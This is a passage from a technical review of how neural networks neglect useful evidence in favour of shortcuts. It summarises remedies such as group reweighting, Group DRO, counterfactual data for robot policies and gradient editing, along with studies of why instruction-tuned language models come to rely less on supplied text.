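A later start lowered the caption loss, the opposite of what one would expect from vision laziness, but it didn't consistently improve the answers to questions about images. The caption loss may be misleading, because a model can also reduce it by learning the typical wording of captions, and the models that started late trained more intensively on captions at the end. The model in the last row trained only on captions after the switch, which ruined its handling of ordinary text. Liew and colleagues recommend an early start for this reason, and because the late start's advantage in caption loss shrank from 0.159 in a smaller model to 0.095 in this one.

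All three studies used pretrained image encoders, at least in their main experiments. The networks that lost the use of a blurred half, however, had to learn their early visual layers from scratch while that half was blurred. A language model that receives images late has an easier task, because the features it needs already exist and it only has to learn to use them.

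## Which changes to the training data make a model use neglected evidence?

When a shortcut already gives the right answer, training can't reward a model for using the cue it neglects. Most remedies therefore add examples where the shortcut fails or is absent, or give those examples more weight.

Suppose that in 1,000 photographs of birds, the background agrees with the label in 950 and disagrees in 50. A model that uses only the background is 95% accurate. If each of the 50 exceptions counts 19 times, together they weigh as much as the other 950, and the model's weighted accuracy falls to 50%. The loss changes even more. If the model assigns 95% probability to the label the background suggests, its loss is about 0.05 on each picture that agrees and 3.0 on each exception. The weights raise its average loss from 0.20 to 1.52, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both labels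 equal probability. Because the background no longer predicts the label in the reweighted data, relying on it can't reduce the training signal the network needs to learn about the birds.

The weights add no information, though. There are still only 50 different exceptions, and a large network can memorise them.

### Giving the exceptions more weight

To reweight a real dataset, someone labels each example with its group, such as "waterbird on land". Each example then gets a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, and training proceeds as usual. The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training pictures, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. To balance the dataset's four groups, each of those 56 pictures needs about 21 times the average weight.

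Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights during training instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to neural networks. If *L*ₖ is the average loss over the *n*ₖ examples in group *k*, the method minimises

*J* = max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₘ), where *L*ₖ = (1/*n*ₖ) Σ loss(example in group *k*).

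*J* depends only on the worst group, however small that group is. In the example with 1,000 birds, the background-only model has a *J* of 3.0 and blind guessing has a *J* of 0.69. As training improves the model's performance on one group, another group becomes the worst and receives more weight.

This formula alone achieved little on two of Sagawa and colleagues' three datasets. Their networks could fit every training example, and once a network does that, no group has any training loss left to reduce. Multiplying a tiny learning signal by 19 doesn't help much either. The method worked well only when the researchers prevented a perfect fit, either by penalising large weights heavily or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new examples.

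| Dataset | Ordinary training, full length | Group DRO, full length | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping made ordinary training much worse on the two image datasets. When a network can't fit every example, minimising the average loss favours errors on the small groups. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by only 1 to 3 points compared with ordinary training stopped at the same time. Izmailov and colleagues later found that gains of this kind come mostly from better weights in the last layer.

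The main drawback is the labelling. For comments that may be toxic, for example, someone has to record every demographic group that each comment mentions. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, also notes that Group DRO can overfit small groups. Nguyen instead trains the features on one part of the data and a new classification layer on another, so that this layer doesn't depend on examples the network has already memorised.

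### When nobody has labelled the exceptions

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a first model's mistakes to find the exceptions. The method trains this model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats each of those examples several times. If the first model has learned only the background, it gets exactly the 50 exceptions wrong, and repeating each of them 19 times balances the data. If the first model trains for too long, it may memorise the exceptions, and the method then has no mistakes to collect.

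Over four datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Without group labels for the training data, it closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. But the researchers found that they still needed group labels for a smaller validation set to choose the length of the first training run and the number of repetitions.

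The method also depends on the first model learning the shortcut before the core feature, which didn't happen on Qiu and colleagues' staircase data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that this assumption lacked theoretical support, and proves that the shortcut dominates in a small network if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

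Balancing the classes while ignoring the groups takes even less work. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier work suggesting that this can improve worst-group accuracy. It makes sense when the rarest group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA. But the shortcut may still predict the label in the balanced data.

None of these methods can work if the training data contain no exceptions. For such data, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, changed the network instead. They passed an image classifier's features through a frozen block of a pretrained language model, hoping that its knowledge of how concepts relate would steer the classifier towards better features. On a version of Waterbirds where the background matched the bird in training, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 12.5%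 to 20.2%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing. On skewed celebrity portraits, accuracy on women who aren't blond rose from 27.7% to 53.8%, which is still close to chance.

### Making new exceptions

Counterfactual examples are copies of training examples with one cue changed and the label corrected if necessary. For instance, one can paste a duck onto a meadow and keep the label "waterbird", or replace the duck on a pond with a sparrow and change the label. Adding 900 such pictures to the 1,000 in the earlier example would give 950 pictures in which the background agrees with the label and 950 in which it doesn't. The balance is the same as with 19-fold weights, but the network sees 950 different exceptions instead of 50, which makes memorising them harder.

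These edits are hard to make well. A visible edge around each pasted bird could become a new shortcut, and a careless edit can make the label wrong. A model may also learn to recognise the artificial examples without learning much about the task, as Elazar and colleagues showed with mismatched sentence pairs.

In *Perturbot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Such models usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. Because the operator reaches for the right object, that object usually fills the wrist camera's view, and a model can learn to grasp whatever fills the view. If an object's name always appears with the same verb, the model can ignore the verb. Because the gripper closes on something in every successful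 demonstration, the model can learn to lift after closing, even if the gripper is empty.

The researchers explain why more demonstrations of the same kind may not help. The shortcut may make the relevant evidence redundant, as when the instructed object always fills the view. The evidence also adds nothing if the decision never varies, as when lifting always follows closing. Recording more successful demonstrations like these changes neither condition.

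They therefore changed the data in several ways. They edited distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path so that the recorded movement remained correct. They wrote more detailed instructions that gave the object's position and distinguishing features. They also cut recordings of random movements and failed attempts into segments, and labelled each segment with what the robot actually did. A failed attempt to pick up a bowl, for instance, may contain a good example of moving an empty gripper to the left and opening it.

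In the test, the robot had to put a named object into a named container in 50 new arrangements. In separate trials, a distracting object was placed near the wrist camera or the gripper was made to close on nothing.

| Training data | Task success | Took the distracting object | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
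| 500, with distracting objects added | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| 500, with detailed instructions | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| 500, with relabelled segments | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| 500, with all three changes | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Doubling the number of demonstrations hardly affected either error, but the changes aimed at each error reduced it sharply. With only 50 arrangements, the success rates are uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points either way, so the gains from single changes could be partly luck. The gain from all three changes together is too large to be luck alone.

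Controls suggest that the content of the added data mattered more than the amount. Placing distracting objects anywhere in the view, including in the gripper's path, lowered success to 40%, because the recorded movement was sometimes wrong for the new scene. Success was 44% with paraphrased instructions and 46% when extra successful demonstrations replaced the relabelled segments. The paper reports that the full method did as well with 125 demonstrations as ordinary training did with 1,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the reduction in data, because the full method also used the recordings of random and failed movements.

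The robot also didn't avoid mistakes by ignoring its camera. It took the distracting object in only 20% of trials where it should not have, but in 90% of trials where the instruction named the object it had to take. Without a wrist camera, a robot took the distracting object even less often, in 12% of trials, but found the instructed one in only 48%. The researchers combine both requirements in a score,

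*GF* = 2*S*(1 − *R*) / (*S* + 1 − *R*),

where *R* measures how much the predicted movement changes after an edit that shouldn't matter, and *S* how much of the required change it makes after an edit that should. A model that ignores its input has *R* = 0 but also *S* = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with success on the shortcut trials, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

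The relabelled segments can teach a robot that closing the gripper isn't always followed by lifting, but not how to recover from an empty grasp. Liu, Sima and colleagues point out that someone has to record a robot reopening its gripper and trying again, because relabelling can't add movements that aren't in the data. The trials checked only whether the robot lifted, so a robot that stopped without trying again would have passed.

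### Making the shortcut unstable

It is sometimes possible to change a model's preference without adding exceptions. *When Listening Becomes Easier*, the study in which each instruction always came with its own visual cue, did this with a method called task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier tries to identify the task from the robot's visual features. The classifier learns in the usual way, but its gradient is reversed before it reaches the part of the network that produces these features, so that part learns to make the classifier fail. Meanwhile, the whole policy continues to learn the recorded movements. The total loss is

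*L* = *L*(action) + *w*·*L*(task),

with the sign of the task gradient flipped for the visual part. The visual features keep changing in whatever way confuses the classifier, while the instruction continues to identify the task reliably. The policy therefore finds the instruction easier to use.

In one simulated set-up, the researchers filmed each of two tasks from its own camera angle, then swapped the angles for the test. The policy π0 took the shortcut of attempting whichever task matched the camera angle in 99% of trials, and it never completed the instructed task. After scrubbing, it never took the shortcut and completed the instructed task in 48% of trials. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, improved from 10% to 73% success on the instructed task, although it hadn't taken the shortcut even before scrubbing. The larger π0.5 improved in only two of three training runs. In the remaining run, it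 still took the shortcut about 90% of the time, and its average success with the familiar camera angles fell from 66% to 45%.

In a real-robot task, the cup's colour and a towel in the background both indicated where to put the cup. When these cues were swapped so that they conflicted with the instruction, a variant of SmolVLA trained without scrubbing followed the cues in every trial. With scrubbing, it followed the instruction in every trial. Each condition had only one training run.

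The researchers also directly penalised attention to the image. This worked almost as well for the SmolVLA models, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of trials and π0.5 in 79%. Reducing attention to the image evidently doesn't guarantee that the instruction controls the movement.

Scrubbing seems to contradict the principle that training needs exceptions, since the cue and the instruction always agreed in the training data. The added loss made the model prefer the instruction, but someone had to decide that the visual features shouldn't identify the task, and had to provide task labels for the classifier. The researchers also used exceptions to choose *w* for each model, relying partly on the model's success on the swapped combinations. They say that how to choose *w* from the familiar combinations alone remains an open problem. They tested only pairs of tasks, so it is unclear how well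 the method works when a robot has to learn hundreds.

### Editing the gradients

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, change how much each training example contributes to learning, and in which direction. Their method compares the gradient of each example with the average gradient on a validation set where the shortcut doesn't determine the answer. Let *A* be the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. Let *R* be the share of the gradient that comes from the words of the final answer instead of the reasoning before it. With the paper's settings, each example gets the score

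*S* = max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5)

and the weight exp(−3*S*). An example with *A* = −0.2 and *R* = 0.7 has a score of 0.7, so it counts only about 12% as much as an example with a score of zero. For examples with low alignment, the method also removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. If a gradient comes mostly from the answer, the method halves that portion.

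The method was tested on three artificial tasks. One was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, when the first number alone usually indicates the answer. On examples across these tasks where the shortcut was wrong, the method scored 87.9%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary training, 19.0% for Just Train Twice and 36.0% for Group DRO.

These figures are weak evidence about large language models, because the model had only 3.2 million parameters and the tasks were simple rules. The comparison is also uneven, because the method repeatedly used 500 validation examples that followed the true rule, and none of the eleven competing methods was plain fine-tuning on those examples. The paper reports 87.9% as its main result but 74.2% in its comparison of settings, for what appear to be the same settings, and doesn't explain the difference.

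The editing rule removes the part of an example's gradient that lies along the direction of the validation gradient whenever *A* is below 0.3. That part is harmful when *A* is negative, because the example's gradient then points away from the validation gradient, but it is helpful when *A* is between 0 and 0.3. Reweighting and gradient editing each reached about 40% on their own, so combining them evidently helps, but the paper's explanation may be wrong.

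### Does the old shortcut survive?

A model can do well on its new training data and still keep an old shortcut. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested this by adding a small box to some CIFAR-10 pictures, with the box's position indicating the class. They trained networks on data where 60% to 90% of the pictures had a box, fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without boxes, and then put the boxes back. The table shows the results for networks that originally saw boxes in 60% of the pictures.

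| Method | Accuracy, no box | Accuracy, box in the right place | Accuracy, box in a random place | Followed the box when the picture showed something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

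After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks recognised three quarters of the pictures without boxes, but when a box was present, they still followed it almost as much as before. Testing them only on pictures without boxes would therefore have made the problem look solved.

The duck and pond example suggests why. The classifier's score is *a*·*c* + *b*·*s*, where *s* represents the shortcut. If the shortcut is absent, *s* is 0, so the gradient for its weight *b* is also 0, and training can increase *a* but leaves *b* as it was. If the shortcut is present and points to the wrong answer, the error reduces *b*. Both kinds of example therefore reward use of the core feature, but only the misleading kind reduces the model's reliance on the shortcut. This probably also explains why last-layer retraining did poorly here. Kirichenko and colleagues had fitted the new layer to examples that included waterbirds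 on land, whereas these pictures contained no boxes.

A large learning rate removed the reliance on boxes in some experiments, but Lubana and colleagues warn that it can also destroy useful features learned in the original training. Fine-tuning also changed the networks' behaviour when every picture in the original training data contained a box. Those networks had learned nothing about the objects, so they had to learn a new way to classify them.

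The last row of the table shows the researchers' own remedy. They noticed that when a fine-tuned network still relied on the same cue, the loss usually didn't rise along the straight line between its old and new weights. Their method adds a term that forces the loss to rise along this line, which drives the network away from its old solution. A second term brings a class's average activations with and without the box closer together, so the method needs pictures of both kinds. It worked well on CIFAR-10 but less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. After the treatment, networks that had originally seen boxes in 90% of the CIFAR-100 pictures still followed the box 46% of the time when the picture showed a different class.

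Fine-tuning can also introduce a shortcut. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) presents a way to remove some of its effect afterwards, without retraining or group labels. The method splits the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix into components ordered by size, then discards the smaller ones. On CivilComments, this shrank the gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The shortcut must therefore have been at least partly separable from what the models had learned about the task, though the researchers describe the evidence as preliminary. A remedy that targets particular layers is harder to choose in advance, because *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* found that the layers that encode a shortcut vary with the dataset and architecture.

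Task scrubbing also leaves traces of the shortcut. After training, the policy mostly followed the instruction, but a new probe could still identify the task from the visual features. Further training without the added loss might therefore bring the shortcut back, but the study didn't test this.

### A case where the mechanism changed

*Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's internal computations before and after removing a shortcut. The model, a small transformer, read text such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by a list that assigned an item to each shape, and had to name the item that belonged to a given colour. It was always right with up to eight shapes, as in training, but its accuracy fell to 37.2% with more.

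The model had learned to link items by position. If red was in the third pair, for example, the model looked for the item that belonged to the third shape, without connecting "red" with "circle". This method works perfectly on lists no longer than those in training, so the training data did not push the model to learn a different one.

The researchers then continued training with pictures of the coloured shapes instead of written descriptions. A shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so counting positions no longer works. Afterwards, they trained the model on 80% text and 20% pictures. The training examples still had no more than eight shapes, but the model's accuracy on longer text lists was now 69.5%.

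Part of the gain could have come from longer inputs, because each picture takes up many tokens. To check this, the researchers inserted meaningless tokens into the text for a model that had never seen pictures. Its accuracy on longer lists rose to 57.5%, so length explains only part of the gain. Accuracy reached 83.6% with both pictures and meaningless tokens.

The researchers tested whether each model linked the items by position or by content. They constructed pairs of inputs for which the two methods would give different answers, copied activations from one input into the processing of the other, and recorded which answer resulted. In its last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position, while the model trained with pictures relied mainly on content. This is stronger evidence than better accuracy alone because it shows that the model trained with pictures reaches its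 answers differently, even on short lists where linking by position would still have worked.

The model kept using the new method after text returned, but a fifth of the examples in that phase still contained pictures. Those examples may have continued to train the model to link by content, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would keep using the method after long training on text alone.

Larger models show a similar difference. Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images, scored 76.0% on a text-only test of retrieving linked facts, while the language model it was built from scored 62.6%. Qwen3-VL-8B also relied more on content relative to position, with a ratio of 2.46 compared with 1.82. However, its developers may have changed other parts of the training when they added images, so the comparison can't show that the images caused these differences.

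## Why do language models stop relying on the text they are given?

Ordinary training data can also lead a model to neglect evidence in its input. For a language model, that evidence is often a document in the prompt, and the competing cue is what the model memorised in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights. The document and the memorised information usually agree, so a test of which one the model relies on has to use cases where they conflict.

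Context reliance is how far a model answers from the supplied text rather than from memory. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts to test this in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys most of Kabul, and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. The question is "What is the capital city of Afghanistan?" A model answers Herat if it uses the passage and Kabul if it uses its memory.

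After pretraining a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. Many of these instructions include a text to summarise or to search for an answer, so instruction fine-tuning should make the model rely more on the text it is given. Goyal and colleagues found that this reliance increases at first but then decreases as fine-tuning continues.

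### A rise and then a fall

They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three public instruction datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca, for up to two epochs, and ran three tests on the models every 50 steps. The first has 400 questions about invented events, like the move to Herat. The second uses biographies with the names swapped, so that Enrico Fermi paints the Mona Lisa. The third asks for a familiar quotation with a new ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy" instead of "fonder".

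When Llama2-7B trained on TULU, its accuracy on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually declined. Its accuracy on the quotations rose from 40% to 70%, then fell. The paper's overall measure of context reliance rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Meanwhile, the model's average score on four standard benchmarks kept improving. One of these, SQuAD, asks questions about a passage that contains the answer. SQuAD's passages are true, so a model can do better on it while relying less on the text.

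Reliance on the input context often peaked well before the end of the first epoch, before the model had seen any example twice, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause of the later drop. The drop occurred even when the prompt told the model to answer only from the input context.

### Examples that memory can already answer

Goyal and colleagues tested whether context reliance falls because fine-tuning teaches the model more facts that contradict the test passages. They removed the 5% of Alpaca examples that mention countries or their capitals, then tested the model on passages with false capitals. Its context reliance still fell. They next kept only the examples that come with a text, about 30% of Alpaca, in case the others were teaching the model to answer from memory. Context reliance fell again, as it did when they trained on SQuAD alone.

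Whether the model relied on the text depended on whether it needed the text to produce the response. A model that already knows which country Lionel Messi plays for doesn't need an overview of his career to answer that question. Part of a response can also make the text redundant. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct words before it, so after the first name in a list of a country's top scorers, it may be able to continue without looking back at which country the user named.

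The researchers therefore measured how well the model could predict each response without the text, and removed the quarter of examples where it did best. Context reliance then barely dropped on Alpaca and didn't drop on SQuAD. The smaller dataset can't fully explain this, because context reliance had still fallen with the 30% subset.

### Why attention might swing back

Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal using a one-layer transformer with a single attention head. Its input is a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The head can get the answer from the context token or, if the model has memorised the fact, from the subject token.

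A small calculation shows how the two kinds of example compete. Suppose the context token alone would give the correct answer a margin of 2. The subject token alone would give it a margin of 0 if the fact is new to the model and 5 if the model has memorised it. If the context has an attention weight of *a* and the subject has the rest, the margin is 2*a* for a new fact and 2*a* + 5(1 − *a*) for a memorised one. Each example then pushes the attention scores in proportion to its gradient factor, 1/(1 + exp(*m*)), times the difference between the tokens' margins. (Both pushes also contain the factor *a*(1 − *a*), which the table leaves out.)

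| Weight on the context | Push towards the context from a new fact | Push towards the subject from a memorised fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

At first, the new facts dominate training because their loss is high. Their loss falls as the attention head learns to attend to the context. Training on the memorised facts then begins to shift attention away from the context, because relying on memory would give those facts a larger margin.

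With small steps, however, the weight in this example would rise to about 0.91, where the two pushes balance, and stay there. The paper's proof produces a fall by choosing a learning rate at which the first step moves attention past that point. The proof covers only two steps, and only the query and key weights are trained. In the real models the fall was gradual, so something probably kept shifting the balance towards memory.

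Another result in the paper suggests memorisation as a possible cause. If the value matrix is trained too, the model starts to memorise the new facts and can then answer examples that once required the context without using it. Goyal and colleagues tried fine-tuning only the query and key matrices, which should limit memorisation. Context reliance improved on the invented events but not on the biographies or quotations, so memorising new facts is at most part of the explanation. They also found that average attention to the context rose and then fell during fine-tuning on Alpaca, as the theory predicts, but they don't claim that this caused the change in the answers.

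### How far better examples help

Filtering works only if the dataset keeps the text separate from the question, and many instruction datasets don't. Training on the filtered data also gave lower scores on the standard benchmarks than training on all of Alpaca.

Training on counterfactual examples, in which the passage contradicts what the model knows, should make the model rely less on memory. Goyal and colleagues added such examples to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size. In each one, they replaced the correct answer in the passage with a different one and kept the question the same. Context reliance improved notably on the biographies, which contain the same kind of swap, but not on the quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. A model that had learned to follow the text should do well on SQuAD, so this model may have learned to avoid the familiar answer instead. When the examples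 added to TULU amounted to only 1%, SQuAD accuracy hardly changed, but context reliance kept declining.

### The role of the chat template

Models can get worse at using the text they are given even when it doesn't conflict with what they have memorized. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. They tested eight open models from five families before and after instruction fine-tuning, and most made more errors after it.

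The errors depended on the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. When Wang and colleagues removed the template, the fine-tuned models recovered, and some did better than their pretrained versions. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, retrieved 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The models had evidently kept the ability to find the sentence, but the template made them use that ability less reliably.

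With the template, a selected attention head in each model gave less weight to the user's text and more to the assistant's. To test whether this mattered, the researchers increased attention to the user's text in two Llama-2 models. The 13-billion-parameter model improved to 93.8%, recovering a little under half of its loss. But its score on DROP, a test that requires calculation with facts from a passage, fell from 46.2 to 45.8. The researchers conclude that the shift in attention may not fully explain the problem.

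They suspect that models learn this bias from instructions that don't require the user's text. To estimate how many instructions do require it, they scored each response by how much attention a small fine-tuned model placed on the user's words while processing it. At their chosen threshold, only 10% of instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM counted as context-dependent. These figures are rough, since attention is an imperfect measure of how much a model uses the text, and other thresholds gave figures from 4% to 34%.

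### A token that asks for the text

Wang and colleagues kept all the instructions for fine-tuning and marked the context-dependent ones with a special indicator token. The model could then learn to associate the token with using the provided text, and users could add it to a prompt when the answer should come from a document.

They tested three pretrained models on three instruction datasets. Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT gained the most, with its retrieval score rising from 33.8% to 70.1%. SQuAD scores rose in all nine combinations, but by less than three points each. The token therefore restored a good deal of context use where the loss was severe and made a small difference elsewhere.

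Scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to general requests, rose in six combinations and fell in three. The model that had gained most at retrieval also had the largest fall, from 6.5 to 5.7. The researchers used the token for every test question, including those without a document, which may have contributed to these losses. They also warn that a model may associate the token with other properties of the selected examples, such as their style.

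### Training with and without supplied text

If redundant text weakens context reliance, training with text may be no better than training without it. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on 29,000 examples, with or without relevant passages, and then tested them on 11 datasets with passages supplied. In one dataset, the passages contradict well-known facts.

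| Pretrained model | Average, trained without text | Average, trained with text | Contradictory passages, trained without text | Contradictory passages, trained with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The models trained with text did better on average, especially when the passage contradicted memory. This is compatible with the fall that Goyal and colleagues observed, because a model trained with text may rely on it less after a peak and still end up relying on it more than a model never trained with any.

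Lee and colleagues also compared each model's activations with and without a passage in the prompt. For Llama 3.1, the average similarity was 0.83 after training without text and 0.55 after training with it, so the passage changed the second model's processing much more. The difference carried over to images when the researchers turned the models into vision-language models by the same procedure. Those whose language model had trained with text described images more accurately and invented fewer details on most measures.

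When no passage was available, the models trained with text did worse on questions that required factual knowledge, although their average on seven general language benchmarks barely changed. In an experiment with false facts, models trained without passages memorised the falsehoods more strongly and lost more of their original knowledge. Models evidently memorise an answer less when they can copy it from a passage.

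For a single model, an even mix of both kinds of example gave the best balance, averaging 55.6. Training two models and choosing between them based on whether the prompt contained a passage did slightly better, averaging 56.7.

### In-context learning that fades

Small transformers trained from scratch can show a similar rise and fall of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer model on sequences of eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a picture to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last picture, so the model could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it instead.

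The researchers tested which strategy the model used by replacing the labels with 0s and 1s assigned at random in each sequence, which made memory useless. The model learned to copy from the context, then lost this ability over millions of further steps, while its training loss continued to fall. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. Deeper models didn't consistently keep the ability longer. With more characters, it faded more slowly, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it from fading at all.

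In the follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) showed that memory doesn't fully replace the context. They used a two-layer model with two labelled pictures in each prompt. When they swapped the labels, the model at first gave the label next to the matching picture, but late in training it gave the memorised one. However, when they left the correct label out of the prompt, it did little better than chance. By the end of training, then, the model was using memory to choose among the labels in the prompt.

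In-context learning and the strategy that replaces it both use heads in the second layer to copy a label from the prompt. The switch occurs in the first layer, whose heads stop linking each label to the picture before it. The two strategies compete, but the slow development of the final one also helps in-context learning to emerge.

The explanation by Goyal and colleagues only partly fits these experiments. In both settings, the model can answer many examples from memory, and its loss keeps falling as it uses the context less. But language models have already memorized information before fine-tuning, while the small transformers had to do so over millions of training steps. Gradient starvation alone would suggest that the model would keep copying from the context, since copying already solved the task and should have left little signal for learning anything else. Having the answer available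 from both the context and memory isn't enough to cause the decline either. In-context learning persisted when the researchers put the exact same picture in the context and at the end, although memory could still have supplied the label. Presumably the model stops using the context only if another strategy eventually gives it a lower loss.

### What more reliance costs

Training a model to stay close to a text can make it worse at other tasks, and later training on other tasks can make it less faithful to the text. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from supplied texts, then trained it on general instructions without texts. After the second stage, its score for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Its faithfulness, measured by whether the text supports the response, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on summaries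 and freely worded answers.

The opposite order was tested with Vicuna-7B, a model already trained on conversations. Training it on the text-based tasks made it more faithful to the text it was given, but lowered its score for following instructions by 37.9%. Part of the drop came from its answers becoming shorter, but the score still fell considerably in a separate check restricted to answers of similar length.

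Mixing both kinds of data helped, but the researchers got better results by adding a second step. They had the mixed model generate several responses to each prompt, rated the responses for faithfulness and instruction following, and fine-tuned the model on the best ones. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% compared with mixing alone, and the model followed instructions as well as before. The researchers acknowledge that a model could overfit to the automatic judges that choose the examples, so they included unfamiliar datasets in their tests.

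The same balance matters in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% when the researchers added irrelevant passages, and to 56% when the passages contradicted its memory. A probe could detect such contradictions from the models' activations, with 80–89% accuracy on most datasets it hadn't been trained on. The models therefore encode the conflict even when they don't use the passage in their answers.

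The proposed remedy, ProbeRAG, removes irrelevant statements, marks the ones the probe identifies as contradictory, and fine-tunes the model to attend to them. The training loss is

*L* = (1 − λ)·*L*(answer) + λ·*L*(attention),

where the second term falls as attention to the marked statements rises. On the hardest part of a benchmark with false passages, Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the answer in the passage 22.5% of the time before this training and 87.7% afterwards. Without the probe it still reached 79.3%, so the filtering and fine-tuning account for most of the gain. The model had also trained on other examples from the same benchmark. On SQuAD, its score rose only from 46.0% to 53.3%. Accuracy was highest with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Beyond that, attention to the marked statements kept increasing but accuracy declined, because the model also has to attend to the question and the rest of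 the text.

### When the text is wrong

A high score on these conflict tests means that a model repeats false statements when a passage contains them. That is right if the user asks what a document claims, but not if the user wants to know the capital of Afghanistan and the document is mistaken. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that in three model families, instruction-tuned versions were less likely than base versions to follow a short false statement. The paper interprets this as appropriate scepticism, and reports that the difference appeared only with brief contradictions that had no supporting evidence.

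Scepticism might explain part of the fall that Goyal and colleagues measured, but not all of it. Their quotation task gives the model an instruction about the last word, with no false claim to reject. The fall also persisted when the prompt asked the model to answer only from the context, which makes Herat the right answer whatever the model believes. The retrieval failures that Wang and colleagues found also involved no contradiction.

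Models can also rely too much on a text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradictory source about 94–100% of the time. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, which gave six models an irrelevant passage alongside questions they could already answer. In over 60% of cases, the models disregarded the answer they had learned in training. Language models therefore do not always neglect the text they are given, and whether they do depends heavily on how the prompt presents the conflict.

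How much a model should rely on its context also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between context and memory hardly affect performance on tasks that require little knowledge but substantially impair it on tasks that require a lot. Repeating the context to make a model follow it can help, but does harm when the model should answer from memory. According to the paper, a language model used to grade answers may also favour those that match its own memory, which could distort measurements of context reliance.

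*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) argues that a model's reliance on supplied text should be adjustable, since the quality of that text varies. The indicator token and the choice between two models are simple ways to adjust it, but they respond to a user's request or to the presence of a passage, not to its accuracy. A probe for contradictions can detect that the passage and the model's memory disagree, but not which of them is right.

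## Does reinforcement learning teach a model to use its input or to ignore it?

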